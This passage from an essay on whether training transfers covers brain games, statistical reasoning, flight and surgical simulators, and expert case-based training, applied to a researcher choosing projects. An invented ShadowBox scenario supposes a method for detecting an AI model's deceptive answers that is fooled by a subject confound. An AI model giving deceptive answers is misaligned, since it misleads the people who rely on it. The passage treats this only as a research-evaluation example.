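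An average near zero could also hide a few people who benefit. If one person in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average gain would be 0.03, too small for these studies to detect. Gobet and Sala argue that if some people gained, others must have been harmed, which seems unlikely. Their argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. Still, nobody has shown that some people do benefit, or how to tell in advance who would.

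### Commercial brain training

Companies sell brain-training games by promising far transfer, meaning that a few minutes of practice a day will help people at work, at school or in old age. In 2016 Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed the studies that these companies and their supporters cited as evidence, and concluded that people get better at the games they practise and sometimes at similar tasks. Sala and Gobet report that the studies with active control groups and random assignment showed no far transfer.

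The review is a good reason not to buy a game to become a better decision maker. But most of these games exercise memory, attention or speed, and they rarely teach a principle that players could state and apply elsewhere, so the review does not show that all mental training is useless.

### Why expertise tends to stay where it is

The theory that chess masters recognize tens of thousands of patterns explains why their skill doesn't carry over to other problems. In experiments by Chase and Simon, masters who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct most of it, far more than novices could. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters lost nearly all of their advantage. They had learned arrangements that occur in chess, which don't help them remember anything else. Similarly, Steve Faloon's practice with digits did not improve his memory for consonants.

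Expertise can be narrow even within a field. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that strong chess players did worse on positions from openings they did not specialize in. An alignment researcher who has learned to spot problems in one type of experiment may likewise be worse at spotting them in another.

Sala and colleagues go further and call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition." Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, because the outcomes were mostly cognitive and school tests taken right after training, and the programmes tried to strengthen general abilities through practice. Teaching people an explicit rule of reasoning has had better results.

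### Rules that travel

One such rule is the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Suppose a method for detecting deception catches 70% of deceptive answers in the long run. In a test on ten deceptive answers, it will catch nine or more about 15% of the time and look excellent, but in a test on 100 it will almost never catch 90 or more. The same reasoning applies to a restaurant that served one wonderful meal, or to an athlete's brilliant first month.

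In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett reported that they had taught people this rule in short laboratory sessions. Some participants read an explanation of it, some studied worked examples, and some did both. The researchers then gave them written problems about everyday situations and scored how often and how well they used statistical reasoning. All three kinds of training helped. People who had seen examples from only one subject, such as sports, improved just as much on problems from other subjects as on problems from that subject.

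The participants might have used the rule only because they had just been taught it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which they telephoned students taking a statistics course and asked for their opinions about sports, without mentioning the course. One question was why baseball's best new player usually does less well in his second year. A good statistical answer is that the player probably had some luck in his first year. Students called near the end of the course gave more statistical answers to some questions than students called near the beginning.

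Transfer weakened with time, however. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett tested people immediately after training or two weeks later. Those tested after two weeks did as well as those tested immediately on problems from the subject they had trained on, but worse on problems from a different one. They still did better than people without training.

In a study published in 1990, Darrin Lehman and Nisbett tested undergraduates in their first year and again in their fourth. Social science students improved greatly on written problems about statistics and research methods, and students of natural science and the humanities improved less. On problems in conditional logic (reasoning about "if" and "only if"), natural science and humanities students improved more than social science students. An earlier study of graduate students found that training in psychology and medicine improved statistical reasoning,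 while training in chemistry improved none of the kinds of reasoning tested.

Students improved most on the kinds of reasoning that their subject used. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with small samples and uncertain causes, which chemists can often ignore because they can control their experiments well. If university made people smarter in general, or if the students improved because they were older, the gains should have been similar across subjects. The students chose their own subjects, though, so these differences may not all be due to teaching.

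These results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory better than they may seem to. A restaurant and a baseball season look different, but judging either from a small sample is the same mistake, so the rule is an element they share. The debiasing game that changed students' choices in a business case may have worked in a similar way. Still, most outcomes were answers to short questions, and nobody followed the students to see whether they made better decisions in their own lives.

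### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

People often fail to use a rule they know. *Transfer*, a review of research for biology teachers, notes that students who have learned a concept often don't realize that it applies in a new context, so the teacher has to prompt them.

In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that many people who had read a story containing the idea they needed to solve a problem did not think to use it. The problem was how to destroy a tumour with rays. A strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue around the tumour, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. About 10% of people solved the problem unaided. Others first read a story about a general who divided his army and attacked a fortress along several roads at once. About 30% of them solved the problem without a hint,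 and about 75% did when told to use the story.

In later experiments, people who compared two such stories were more likely to see the connection on their own, probably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories had in common.

### Schooling and intelligence tests

The best evidence that general test scores can rise comes from studies of schooling. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. The estimate was about one point in studies that compared people with similar earlier scores, two in studies of policies that made pupils stay in school longer, and five in studies that compared children of nearly the same age on either side of a cut-off date for starting school. People don't choose their birthdays or their governments' education policies, so the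 last two estimates are unlikely to be due entirely to more intelligent people staying in school longer.

IQ tests measure performance on problems such as completing patterns and defining words, some of which resemble schoolwork. In a 2015 study of people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and were tested again at about 70, Ritchie and two colleagues found that education was linked to particular skills rather than to general ability. The evidence from schools shows that scores on broad tests can rise, but Sala and colleagues point out that if years of school have only a modest effect, a few weeks of training can't be expected to do much.

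### A 20-year follow-up

The ACTIVE trial, a large American experiment, tested cognitive training in adults aged 65 and over. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* reports that three groups trained either their memory, their reasoning or how quickly they processed what they saw, while a fourth had no training. The trained groups had sessions of 60 to 75 minutes twice a week for five to six weeks. The researchers randomly chose half of the trained participants for further sessions 11 and 35 months later.

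*Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) describes speed training as finding visual information on a screen and handling increasingly complex tasks in less time. Two decades after the training, Coe and colleagues (2026) checked the insurance records of 2,021 participants for dementia diagnoses. *Specific brain training regimen linked to lower dementia risk in 20-year study* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who had done speed training and the follow-up sessions were about 25% less likely to have a diagnosis than people without training. If 40 of every 100 people without training were diagnosed, about 30 of every 100 in this group would be.

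Before this result appeared, Gobet and Sala had written that ACTIVE offered no compelling evidence of far transfer to cognitive tests or real-life skills. A dementia diagnosis is very different from a computer task, so the result would be an important case of far transfer if it holds up. But only one of the six combinations of training and follow-up sessions showed a benefit. If no training had any effect and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach the usual significance threshold about 26% of the time. Insurance records also depend on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis.

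The result has little bearing on judgment in any case, because delaying an illness in old age is different from making a healthy person reason better, and the reasoning training did not delay diagnoses.

### Physics puzzles and research judgment

General mental capacity is hard to raise, but practice on one task reliably helps with similar ones. Teaching explicit rules with many uses falls between these cases, because the rules can help with very different problems if people notice where they apply.

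A weekend of physics puzzles is therefore unlikely to make the researcher a better thinker in general. If she mostly learns about pulleys and pendulums, that will help her with other problems about them. But she might also learn a habit that she can put into words, such as writing down how sure she is before she checks an answer, or asking which assumption would change the result if it were wrong. Either habit would help her choose between projects A and B.

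She would still have to remember to use these habits. When she is given a puzzle in a workshop, she knows to think carefully, but a doubtful assumption in a project proposal may look like an ordinary sentence. The experiments on analogies suggest that she should practise each habit on several kinds of problem, including decisions from her own research, and compare the problems.

Even if puzzles help, another use of the weekend might help more. To test this, an experimenter would randomly assign some researchers to puzzles and others to an equally demanding exercise on real research proposals, then have both groups predict the results of new projects. If the two groups did equally well, the puzzles might have helped, but no more than practising on research. Comparing the puzzle group with researchers who took the weekend off couldn't show whether puzzles work better than practising on research.

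## Does practice on simulators and substitute tasks improve real work?

A surrogate task is one that people practise in place of the real one because it is cheaper, safer or quicker to score. Simulators should be the surrogate tasks most likely to improve real work, because their designers know what the real task is. They can copy the parts that matter, then watch trainees do the real task to see whether the practice helped. Physics puzzles, by contrast, have little in common with choosing a research project, so someone who practises on them can only hope that something carries over.

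Airlines rely heavily on simulators. *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (2018) describes "zero-flight-time" training, in which pilots do all their training and testing in a simulator. Their first flight in the real aircraft is supervised and carries passengers.

### Hours saved in the air

The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of flying hours that a simulator saves, divided by the number of hours spent in it. Suppose student pilots need 10 hours in an aircraft to reach a certain standard, but only 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator:

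ratio = (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6

Each hour in the simulator replaced 36 minutes of flying, so the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% of an hour in the aircraft.

The first few hours in a simulator usually save the most training time on the real task. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their flying lessons. The last column shows total costs, based on hourly rates with an instructor of $22 in the aircraft and $16 in the trainer.

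| Hours in trainer | Flying hours needed to pass | Average ratio | Ratio for the added hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | | | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

At these prices, a trainer hour pays for itself if it saves at least 16/22 = 0.73 of a flying hour. Seven hours in the trainer saved an average of 0.97 flying hours each, but the last four cost $64 and saved only $36 worth of flying. Students who spent 11 hours in the trainer cost slightly more to train than students who never used it.

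These figures cover only the 46 students who passed. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's flying reached the required standard, regardless of when the student took the final test. The savings were nearly the same, but students varied so much on this measure that differences this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

The ratio also depends on how instructors use the machine. In 1969, when this trainer was new and the instructors were enthusiastic, 11 hours in it saved 11 hours of flying. In 1972, the saving on a comparable measure was 7.2 hours. The difference could also be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors had lost patience with trainers that kept breaking down.

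Larger reviews also favour simulators. Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training* describes a 1992 meta-analysis by the US Navy's training systems centre, which searched 247 articles and reports and found 26 experiments with enough data to analyse. In the 19 experiments on jet pilots, more than 90% of the comparisons favoured combining simulator and aircraft training over training in the aircraft alone. This is strong evidence that adding simulator training helps, but the percentage doesn't show how much it helps.

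### From a screen to an operating room

Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, tested whether surgical skill transfers in the same way. They randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons at Yale to the usual training with or without added practice on a virtual-reality simulator. On the simulator, which showed no organs, trainees used two surgical instruments to position a sphere inside a box on the screen and touch it with an electric hook. They practised until they had matched, twice in a row, a standard set by four experienced surgeons, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

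Every trainee then separated a real patient's gallbladder from the liver with an electric hook, under supervision. Neither the supervising surgeons nor the two surgeons who later reviewed the videos knew who had used the simulator. The reviewers noted, minute by minute, whether any of eight types of error had occurred. Simulator-trained surgeons made an average of 1.19 errors per operation, and the others made 7.38. Supervisors had to take over six times, always from someone who had not trained on the simulator.

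According to the abstract, the trained group was also 29% faster, but the results section reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Slower operations gave the raters more time to record errors, but if both groups had made errors at the same rate per minute, the untrained group would have had about 1.4 times as many errors, not six times as many.

This is impressive transfer from such an abstract exercise. But only eight people trained on the simulator, each did one operation, and the researchers did not measure whether patients recovered better. The trained group also had several extra hours of supervised practice, so the trial can't show whether the simulator was better than another use of those hours.

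### Test scores, behaviour and patients

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies with 35,226 trainees. The simulators ranged from plastic models and mannequins to virtual reality, and the comparison was always with no simulator training. Two thirds of the studies tested only one group, before and after training, so the results from randomized trials are more trustworthy.

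| What the researchers measured | Effect size, all studies | Effect size, randomized trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, usually in a written test | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Technique in a test setting | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Technique and other behaviour with real patients | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients, such as complications | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Cook and colleagues found large effects on how trainees treated patients and moderate effects on patient outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means the average patient of a simulator-trained professional did better than about 64% of patients treated by professionals without that training.

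A smaller effect on patients is expected because their recovery also depends on their illness and the rest of the team. The test-setting results may also be inflated, because trainees usually took the test on the simulator they had practised on. Only 14% of the studies of technique used a different one. But the table's rows come from different studies, so it doesn't show how much one group's improvement benefited its patients.

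Almost any training should beat no training, so traditional teaching is a stricter comparison. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (2023) reports on 59 randomized trials from 2011 to 2021 that compared simulation with traditional teaching on the same topic, with final tests held away from the simulators. Simulation had an average effect of 0.80, but this figure combines written exams, procedures on animal models and work with patients. The paper concludes that the direct effect on patients still needed better studies.

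Results for a single operation are more mixed. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 randomized trials of gallbladder removal, on patients or on pigs' organs. Compared with no extra training, virtual reality training shortened the operation by about eight minutes and raised scores on one standard rating scale, but made no significant difference on another. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency* describes a trial of 100 medical students in which those trained on a simulator were faster and moved their instruments less than untrained students, but raters did not judge their work significantly better. Simulators can easily score speed and economy of movement, so trainees may improve on those first.

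### Which parts need to be realistic?

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real thing. Functional fidelity is how closely it behaves like the real thing, so that the same information calls for the same action and the action has the same effect. A flight program run on an ordinary computer with a keyboard for controls has very low physical fidelity. But if raising the nose makes the airspeed fall as it would in a real aircraft, the program has good functional fidelity in that respect.

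Dennis and Harris, in *Computer-based simulation as an adjunct to Ab initio flight training*, tested how much a simulator's controls matter. Before their first manoeuvres in the air, one group of student pilots practised on a desktop computer with realistic flight controls, and another used only the keyboard. Both groups then flew better than students who had not practised. The keyboard group could not have learned the correct hand movements, so something else must have helped them, perhaps learning which instruments to watch and what to do next. However, students who had used the realistic controls found flying less demanding than the keyboard group did.

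Expensive motion systems often add little. Walker found in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training* that a moving seat made no significant difference to pilots' performance in 13 of 18 comparisons, made it worse in four and improved it in one, but better visuals helped. However, he measured how well pilots flew the simulator, which may differ from how well they would later fly an aircraft. Motion may also matter more for some aircraft than for others. *Beyond Full Flight Simulators*, a 2025 paper on helicopter training, names limited motion as a key concern about replacing large simulators with virtual-reality headsets.

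More realistic simulators haven't clearly worked better for training surgeons either. In Humm and colleagues' review, five trials compared virtual reality with simpler simulators, such as a box in which trainees use real instruments while watching a screen. One trial favoured virtual reality, one favoured the simpler training, and the other three had mixed results or found no difference. These trials don't prove that the two are equally good, but they give hospitals little reason to pay more for virtual reality.

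Cheap simulators can work as well as expensive ones because a beginner uses only a few features of the real situation. For example, a detailed picture of a liver adds nothing to an exercise in coordinating two instruments. A realistic detail is worth paying for if the trainee will rely on it in the real task, in which case it must be accurate.

### When training makes people worse

Practice on a misleading simulator can do harm, which psychologists call negative transfer. Våpenstad, Hofstad and colleagues, in *Lack of Transfer of Skills After Virtual Reality Simulator Training*, randomly assigned 30 medical students and new doctors to a surgical simulator or to no practical training. The simulator's handles pushed back to imitate the feel of tissue. The trained group reached the required standard after about three hours of practice. Both groups then removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver,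 and surgeons who did not know who had trained rated the untrained group higher on depth perception, efficiency and the use of both hands.

Våpenstad and colleagues blame the handles, which probably added friction that real instruments don't have. In an earlier study that used a similar programme with different handles and the force feedback turned off, skills did transfer. Missing feedback may therefore be less harmful than false feedback. Våpenstad's study had only 30 participants, so its result could still be due to chance (p = 0.047 for the average rating). The researchers also suggest that training may have made the students overconfident.

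In a much more serious example, American Airlines flight 587 flew into the turbulent wake of another jet soon after leaving New York in November 2001. The first officer pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard in turn until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), issued by the US accident investigation board after the crash, criticizes a simulator exercise in the airline's training programme. The exercise showed wake turbulence rolling a large airliner much further than it probably would in reality. It also temporarily weakened the controls so that pilots could not stop the roll, and it encouraged them to use the rudder. The simulator did not reproduce the sideways forces that using the rudder this way would put on a real aircraft, so pilots could practise a dangerous response and see it work.

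The training was not the only cause. According to the board's findings, which the FAA (2022) reproduces, the first officer already tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and this aircraft's rudder pedals were unusually sensitive. The board concluded only that the exercise could have given him an exaggerated idea of the danger. It also suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be safer for teaching pilots about such emergencies because they would be less likely to teach something false.

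### What a surrogate task must share with the real one

The exercise looked realistic but misrepresented three things that any substitute task must reproduce. First, the cues a trainee learns to respond to must predict the same things in the substitute and the real task, but in the simulator a moderate disturbance led to an extreme roll. Second, the trainee must face the same decision, with the same options and the same effects from each control. Third, good and bad choices must have the same consequences, because more practice makes the trainee more dangerous if a choice that would break a real aircraft earns a good score.

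Seymour's exercise with spheres and boxes met these conditions for a narrow part of surgery. Trainees had to position an object with one hand and apply heat precisely with the other, and they lost marks for touching the wrong place. The exercise did not teach them to decide whether a patient needed an operation.

Resemblance to real work is only a reason to expect transfer, so trainers also need to test for it. A quick test is whether experienced people do better on the substitute task than beginners. If they don't, the task probably misses something important. Våpenstad's team had already tried this with their simulator, which failed to separate the two groups properly.

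Another test is whether people's scores on the surrogate predict how well they do the real task. Våpenstad's simulator did better here. Students who needed fewer attempts to pass the training later got higher ratings on the pig's liver, with a correlation of 0.66. Yet the training as a whole seems to have made students worse. The simulator may have revealed who was already good with their hands without improving anyone's surgery, so a surrogate can help select people even if practicing on it doesn't make them better at the real task.

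Only a randomized trial that measures people's real work can show whether a simulator also trains them. The result applies only to the equipment and programme in that trial, as the change of handles illustrates. Våpenstad and colleagues report that in 2013 only eight of the 33 simulated surgical procedures on the market had been part of any validation study.

Suppose the researcher choosing between projects A and B practises by reading descriptions of old experiments, with the results hidden, and predicting which ones gave a clear answer. The cues are realistic if the descriptions contain only what people knew beforehand. But she is predicting results rather than choosing how to spend six months, and a clear answer to a trivial question counts as much as a clear answer to an important one. The exercise could therefore make her better at judging whether project A will work without teaching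 her to judge whether it is worth doing.

### If nobody can observe the real task

Even in aviation, trainers can't check every simulated task against real flying. They can compare students' landings in a simulator with their landings in an aircraft, but they can't roll a full airliner violently to see whether the crew recovers. The exercise that the board criticized was for this kind of emergency, so simulators' good record with ordinary flying did not show that they were accurate for it.

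Trainers could still have checked the exercise against what engineers knew. The aircraft's design rules were written for a pilot who makes one full rudder movement and then returns to steady flight, not one who makes a rapid series of movements in opposite directions. Comparing the two could have revealed that the exercise left out a crucial consequence. This kind of check needs a well-tested theory of the real task, and researchers who use present AI models as stand-ins for future ones have much less theory to rely on.

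Another option is to check the surrogate against an earlier, observable outcome. Suppose scores on the researcher's exercise correlate at 0.5 with how well she and her colleagues choose projects that give clear results within six months. Suppose also that success at this correlates at 0.3 with choosing projects that matter ten years later. If the exercise is related to long-term success only through the six-month results, its correlation with long-term success is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so exercise scores explain about 2% of the variance in long-term success.

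Even that small positive number depends on the assumption, without which the two correlations allow any value from −0.68 to 0.98. The true value could be negative if, for example, people do well on the exercise by favouring safe, unimportant questions.

The researcher could practise on several substitute tasks with different weaknesses, such as old experiments, small new experiments and proposals from another field. If practice on one improved her results on the others, she would have some evidence that she had learned more than how to do well on that one task. But if all of them rewarded quick, clear answers, she could improve on every one and still choose the wrong project.

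## Can hard cases and comparison with experts speed up expertise?

Simulators and other substitute tasks copy the situation in which someone will work. Another approach starts with experts and tries to pass on what they learned from their hardest cases. In *Accelerated Expertise*, Hoffman, Ward and Feltovich (2013) ask whether training can compress years of experience into much less time. Hoffman and Feltovich (2010) had already made the case for this in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a long report for the US Air Force. They argue that people take so long to become experts partly because most work is routine. Difficult cases are rare, come in no useful order and often go to senior colleagues.

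Their remedy is "tough case time compression", which means collecting difficult cases in a library and having trainees work through them one after another. If a technician repairs 200 faults a year and 5% of them are difficult, she sees ten difficult ones a year. A library of 40 would hold four years' worth, and at half an hour each, she could finish them in 20 hours.

This arithmetic assumes that hard cases are what makes experience valuable, and that a case in a library teaches as much as a real one. Hoffman and Feltovich themselves hope to save only a few of the early years, before someone can work unsupervised, and expect that getting from there to expertise will still take a long time. They also warn that a run of hard cases can exhaust people, and that rare cases are worth the time only if they have important consequences.

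### What the nurses had noticed

Someone has to find the cases and work out what made them hard. Experts often can't explain this when asked directly, so researchers use cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for interviewing experts in detail about particular incidents.

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By asking about specific incidents, the researchers identified the nurses' cues, including several that no nursing or medical publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge could have misled a new nurse. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses from a different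 hospital and built a training programme around them. The programme spread widely.

The method suits this problem because researchers can check the nurses' judgments against later blood tests for infection. But these interviews, like Klein's with fire commanders, can't show how often the experts were wrong. The programme's popularity also doesn't show that the nurses who took it detect infections earlier.

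### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for events that few of them had ever faced, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein later developed his method under the name ShadowBox. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe how it works:

1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
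2. At each one she ranks a few options, usually between three and six, and writes down her reasons. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for.
3. She sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. If the experts disagreed, she also sees a minority view.
4. She compares their reasons with hers and writes down what they noticed that she had missed.

Klein and Borders think people enjoy finding out whether they matched the experts, but most of the learning comes from comparing their reasons with the experts'. They trace this idea to Bloom and Broder, who in 1950 gave students who did badly on multiple-choice tests the transcripts of successful students thinking aloud. The weaker students had to work out for themselves how their own thinking differed, and their scores improved. ShadowBox is also easy to repeat, because the experts work through each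 scenario once and don't have to attend the training.

An invented scenario shows how this training might work for research projects. A team's new detection method caught 95% of an AI model's deceptive answers in a first test, and the team has funding for six more weeks. The trainee ranks three options: test the method on four more models, check whether it is responding to something other than deception, or publish now. She ranks testing more models first, because a method that works on only one model isn't much use.

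Four of the five panel members ranked the check first. They noticed that all the deceptive answers in the test were about finance and all the honest ones were about cooking, so the method might only be detecting the subject. The fifth preferred to test the method on the extra models first, because that would take two days and the check would be unnecessary if the method failed. The trainee writes, "I didn't ask how else the two sets of answers differed." At the next decision point, she learns that the method was detecting the subject, and she ranks ways to spend the remaining weeks.

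Klein and Borders report three evaluations of ShadowBox:

| Trainees | Comparison group | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 newly promoted fire officers | 15 officers who got no expert feedback | Score of 86.9 on the last scenario, against 73.6 |
| 29 Marines | 31 Marines who got no expert feedback | 59% of top choices on the last scenario, against 44% |
| 30 army lieutenants | None | 48% of top choices on the first scenario, 58% on the last |

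Hintze ran the study of fire officers himself and led the discussions. He didn't take the officers' starting scores into account, so the trained group may have been better from the beginning.

The Marines spent about three hours on four scenarios about dealing with civilians abroad, without any discussion. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the 15-point gap is about one extra match in every two scenarios. The trained group rose from 46% to 59%. Klein and Borders don't give a starting average for the other group, but their figures for individual changes imply that it fell from about 53% to 44%. Half of each group saw the scenarios in reverse order, so harder scenarios at the end can't easily explain the fall. Perhaps the second group lost interest after hours of ranking options without finding out how they had done. If so, feedback helped the trained group partly by keeping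 them trying.

The trained Marines also all came from one base, while the comparison group came from two, but scores at the two bases were similar. The lieutenants used tablets and took only 47 minutes on average. They had no comparison group, so their gain could reflect an easier final scenario or familiarity with the format.

None of the three evaluations measured whether people later did their jobs better. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the experts translates into performance at work.

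### Faults, battlefields and baseball pitches

Sherlock, a computer tutor developed for the US Air Force, has stronger evidence behind it. It trained technicians who use a large, complicated test station to find faults in electronics from F-15 fighters. The tutor simulated the station and gave trainees progressively harder faults to find. Trainees could ask for coaching, and afterwards they compared their solution with a master technician's.

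Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, reports an experiment at three air bases in which 18 technicians used the tutor and 23 did not. The technicians averaged 33 months' experience. Thirteen masters, who averaged more than ten years, provided a standard for comparison.

| Average test score | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Masters |
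|---|---|---|---|
| Talking through how to find a fault | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Talking through a fault on unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test on unfamiliar equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored technicians did at least as well as the masters on the equipment they had practised on, and much of the improvement carried over to equipment they had never seen. They were also much less likely to swap parts, which technicians tend to do when they run out of ideas.

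Hoffman and Feltovich repeat a well-known estimate that about 25 hours with Sherlock were worth four years on the job. Gott's results make this believable for diagnosing difficult faults. They don't show that the trainees had learned everything else a technician picks up in four years, and the masters were still ahead on unfamiliar equipment. The tests also involved describing repairs rather than making them.

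The evaluation of a later Navy tutor for computer troubleshooting came closer to measuring real work. According to Hoffman and Feltovich, 32 students who had used the tutor solved 97% of a set of test problems, while technicians with about seven years' experience solved about 85%. Aboard a deployed ship, supervisors rated most of the students' contributions to real repairs as substantial or essential.

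The US Army's Think Like a Commander programme deals with situations that have no single fault to find. Officers watch a battlefield situation unfold for two to four minutes, then list what a commander should consider before deciding (Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz, 2007, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*). Experts had identified about 24 important considerations for each situation, which fall under eight habits, such as remembering that the enemy is also thinking and considering how long each action will take. Officers get less time to answer as the course goes on.

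*Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier) found significant gains in officers' ability to pick out the critical information. *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Thinking in United States Army Captains* (Shadrick, 2006) found that trained captains scored higher than lieutenant colonels who had not had the training. However, only the captains had practised making the kind of list on which the officers were scored. An officer can also list all 24 considerations and still give too much weight to the wrong one.

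Some evidence indicates that the scores reflect more than familiarity with the exercise. Shadrick and colleagues tested 143 officers and found that those who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did better. Among those who hadn't, scores rose with rank. This suggests that the test measures something officers learn from experience, but it doesn't show that raising a captain's score makes him a better commander. The closest evidence on that point is Hoffman and Feltovich's report that the training also improved the orders captains wrote for their companies.

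Perceptual training uses many more cases and spends only seconds on each. In one version for baseball, a batter watches a video that cuts out soon after the ball leaves the pitcher's hand, then says what kind of pitch it was. At ten seconds each, he could judge 300 pitches in 50 minutes, as many as he might face in 20 to 60 games. Hoffman and Feltovich cite research in sport showing that such practice also improves recognition in live tests. They also cite a warning from the instructional designer Peter Fadde that perceptual training can't replace teaching beginners the rules and concepts of their field.

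The video's maker knows what kind of pitch it was, so this training has the advantage of teaching the truth rather than an expert's opinion. But it trains batters only to recognize pitches, not to hit them. It also needs many cases with clear answers, in which the first moments of the pitch contain a clue.

### Why the cases should differ

Cognitive flexibility theory, which Rand Spiro and colleagues developed largely from studies of medical students, concerns how people learn in ill-structured fields such as business. Concepts in these fields vary much more from case to case than a curveball in baseball, which looks much the same from one game to the next.

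Teachers usually begin with a simple version of a difficult idea and add complications later. Spiro and colleagues found that students often hold on to the simple version and explain away evidence against it. They recommend presenting several dissimilar cases of the same idea early, then returning to each case from different points of view. An expert who meets something new can then combine parts of several old cases instead of looking for one that matches.

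For example, a researcher might learn that the method in the ShadowBox scenario failed because the test answers differed in subject. If that were her only example of a misleading result, she might check every project for differences in subject and feel safe when she found none. She would learn more by comparing that example with a method that worked only on small models and a benchmark whose questions had leaked into the training data, because all three results looked better than they were, but for different reasons.

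Learning from varied cases takes a lot of time, and Commoncog points out that it is a poor way to learn subjects with consistent rules. Anyone who wants to solve quadratic equations, for example, should learn the formula. The theory also doesn't specify how much variety is enough. Hoffman and Feltovich call it "lopsided" for this reason, because too much complexity can leave a learner unable to act. They add that extreme cases can set back intermediate learners, and suggest mixing rare cases with routine ones so that trainees can see the difference.

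The studies of medical students support the claim that simplified teaching can cause lasting misunderstandings more strongly than the claim that varied cases are the best remedy. The theory is a good reason to train on varied problems rather than many versions of the same one, but it gives little guidance on which problems to choose.

### If the experts are wrong

ShadowBox and Think Like a Commander both score people on how closely they match experts. Closer agreement makes a trainee more accurate only if the experts are accurate.

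Suppose trainees choose the better of two projects, and training raises their agreement with a panel from 60% to 80%. Suppose also that they are just as likely to agree with the panel when it is wrong as when it is right. A trainee is right if she agrees with a panel that is right or disagrees with one that is wrong, so:

trainee's accuracy = agreement × panel's accuracy + (1 − agreement) × (1 − panel's accuracy)

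| Panel's accuracy | Trainees' accuracy before | Trainees' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% |

The trainer would see the same 20-point rise in agreement in all three cases, even though the trainees in the last row had become worse at choosing projects.

ShadowBox shows trainees the experts' reasons, so they could in principle accept the good ones and reject the bad. But persuasive reasons can be wrong. Hoffman and Feltovich describe an expert who looked at an aerial photograph of a tropical area for two minutes and warned that anyone sent there would risk bacterial infection. He had worked out the shape of the bedrock from the shape of the treetops, and had spotted a pond with no stream running out of it. He reasoned that stagnant water in that climate was almost certain to contain bacteria. The reasoning is impressive, but only a water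 sample could show whether he was right.

The Marines' training shows how much can depend on the choice of experts. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five whose answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach, which was to seek civilians' trust. They had a plausible reason, since those five had extensive combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. They also based the approach on interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, including many whose peers and supervisors thought they handled civilians well. Still, the Marines' scores measured agreement with three people whose answers already fitted the researchers' theory. The training probably helped if the approach is right, but we can't judge from the scores whether it is.

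### Cases with known outcomes

Trainers can reduce this problem by using cases whose outcomes they know, as Sherlock does. They should first test the experts on these cases, and can then show trainees the experts' reasons followed by the result. If a panel chose the better of two options in 35 out of 50 past cases, it would almost certainly be doing better than chance. With 14 out of 20, the trainers should be less confident, because someone guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

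Someone who knows how a project ended may give the answer away when describing the case, for instance by mentioning finance and cooking even though nobody on the team had thought about subjects at the time. A trainer could avoid this by using the original proposal. The experts must not know the outcome either, which is hard to arrange in a small field where everyone has heard of the famous successes and failures.

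A sensible project can fail through bad luck, so trainers should ask the panel and the trainees for probabilities and score those probabilities over many cases. Even a large library of cases will have few outcomes for projects that teams turned down.

### Panels that disagree

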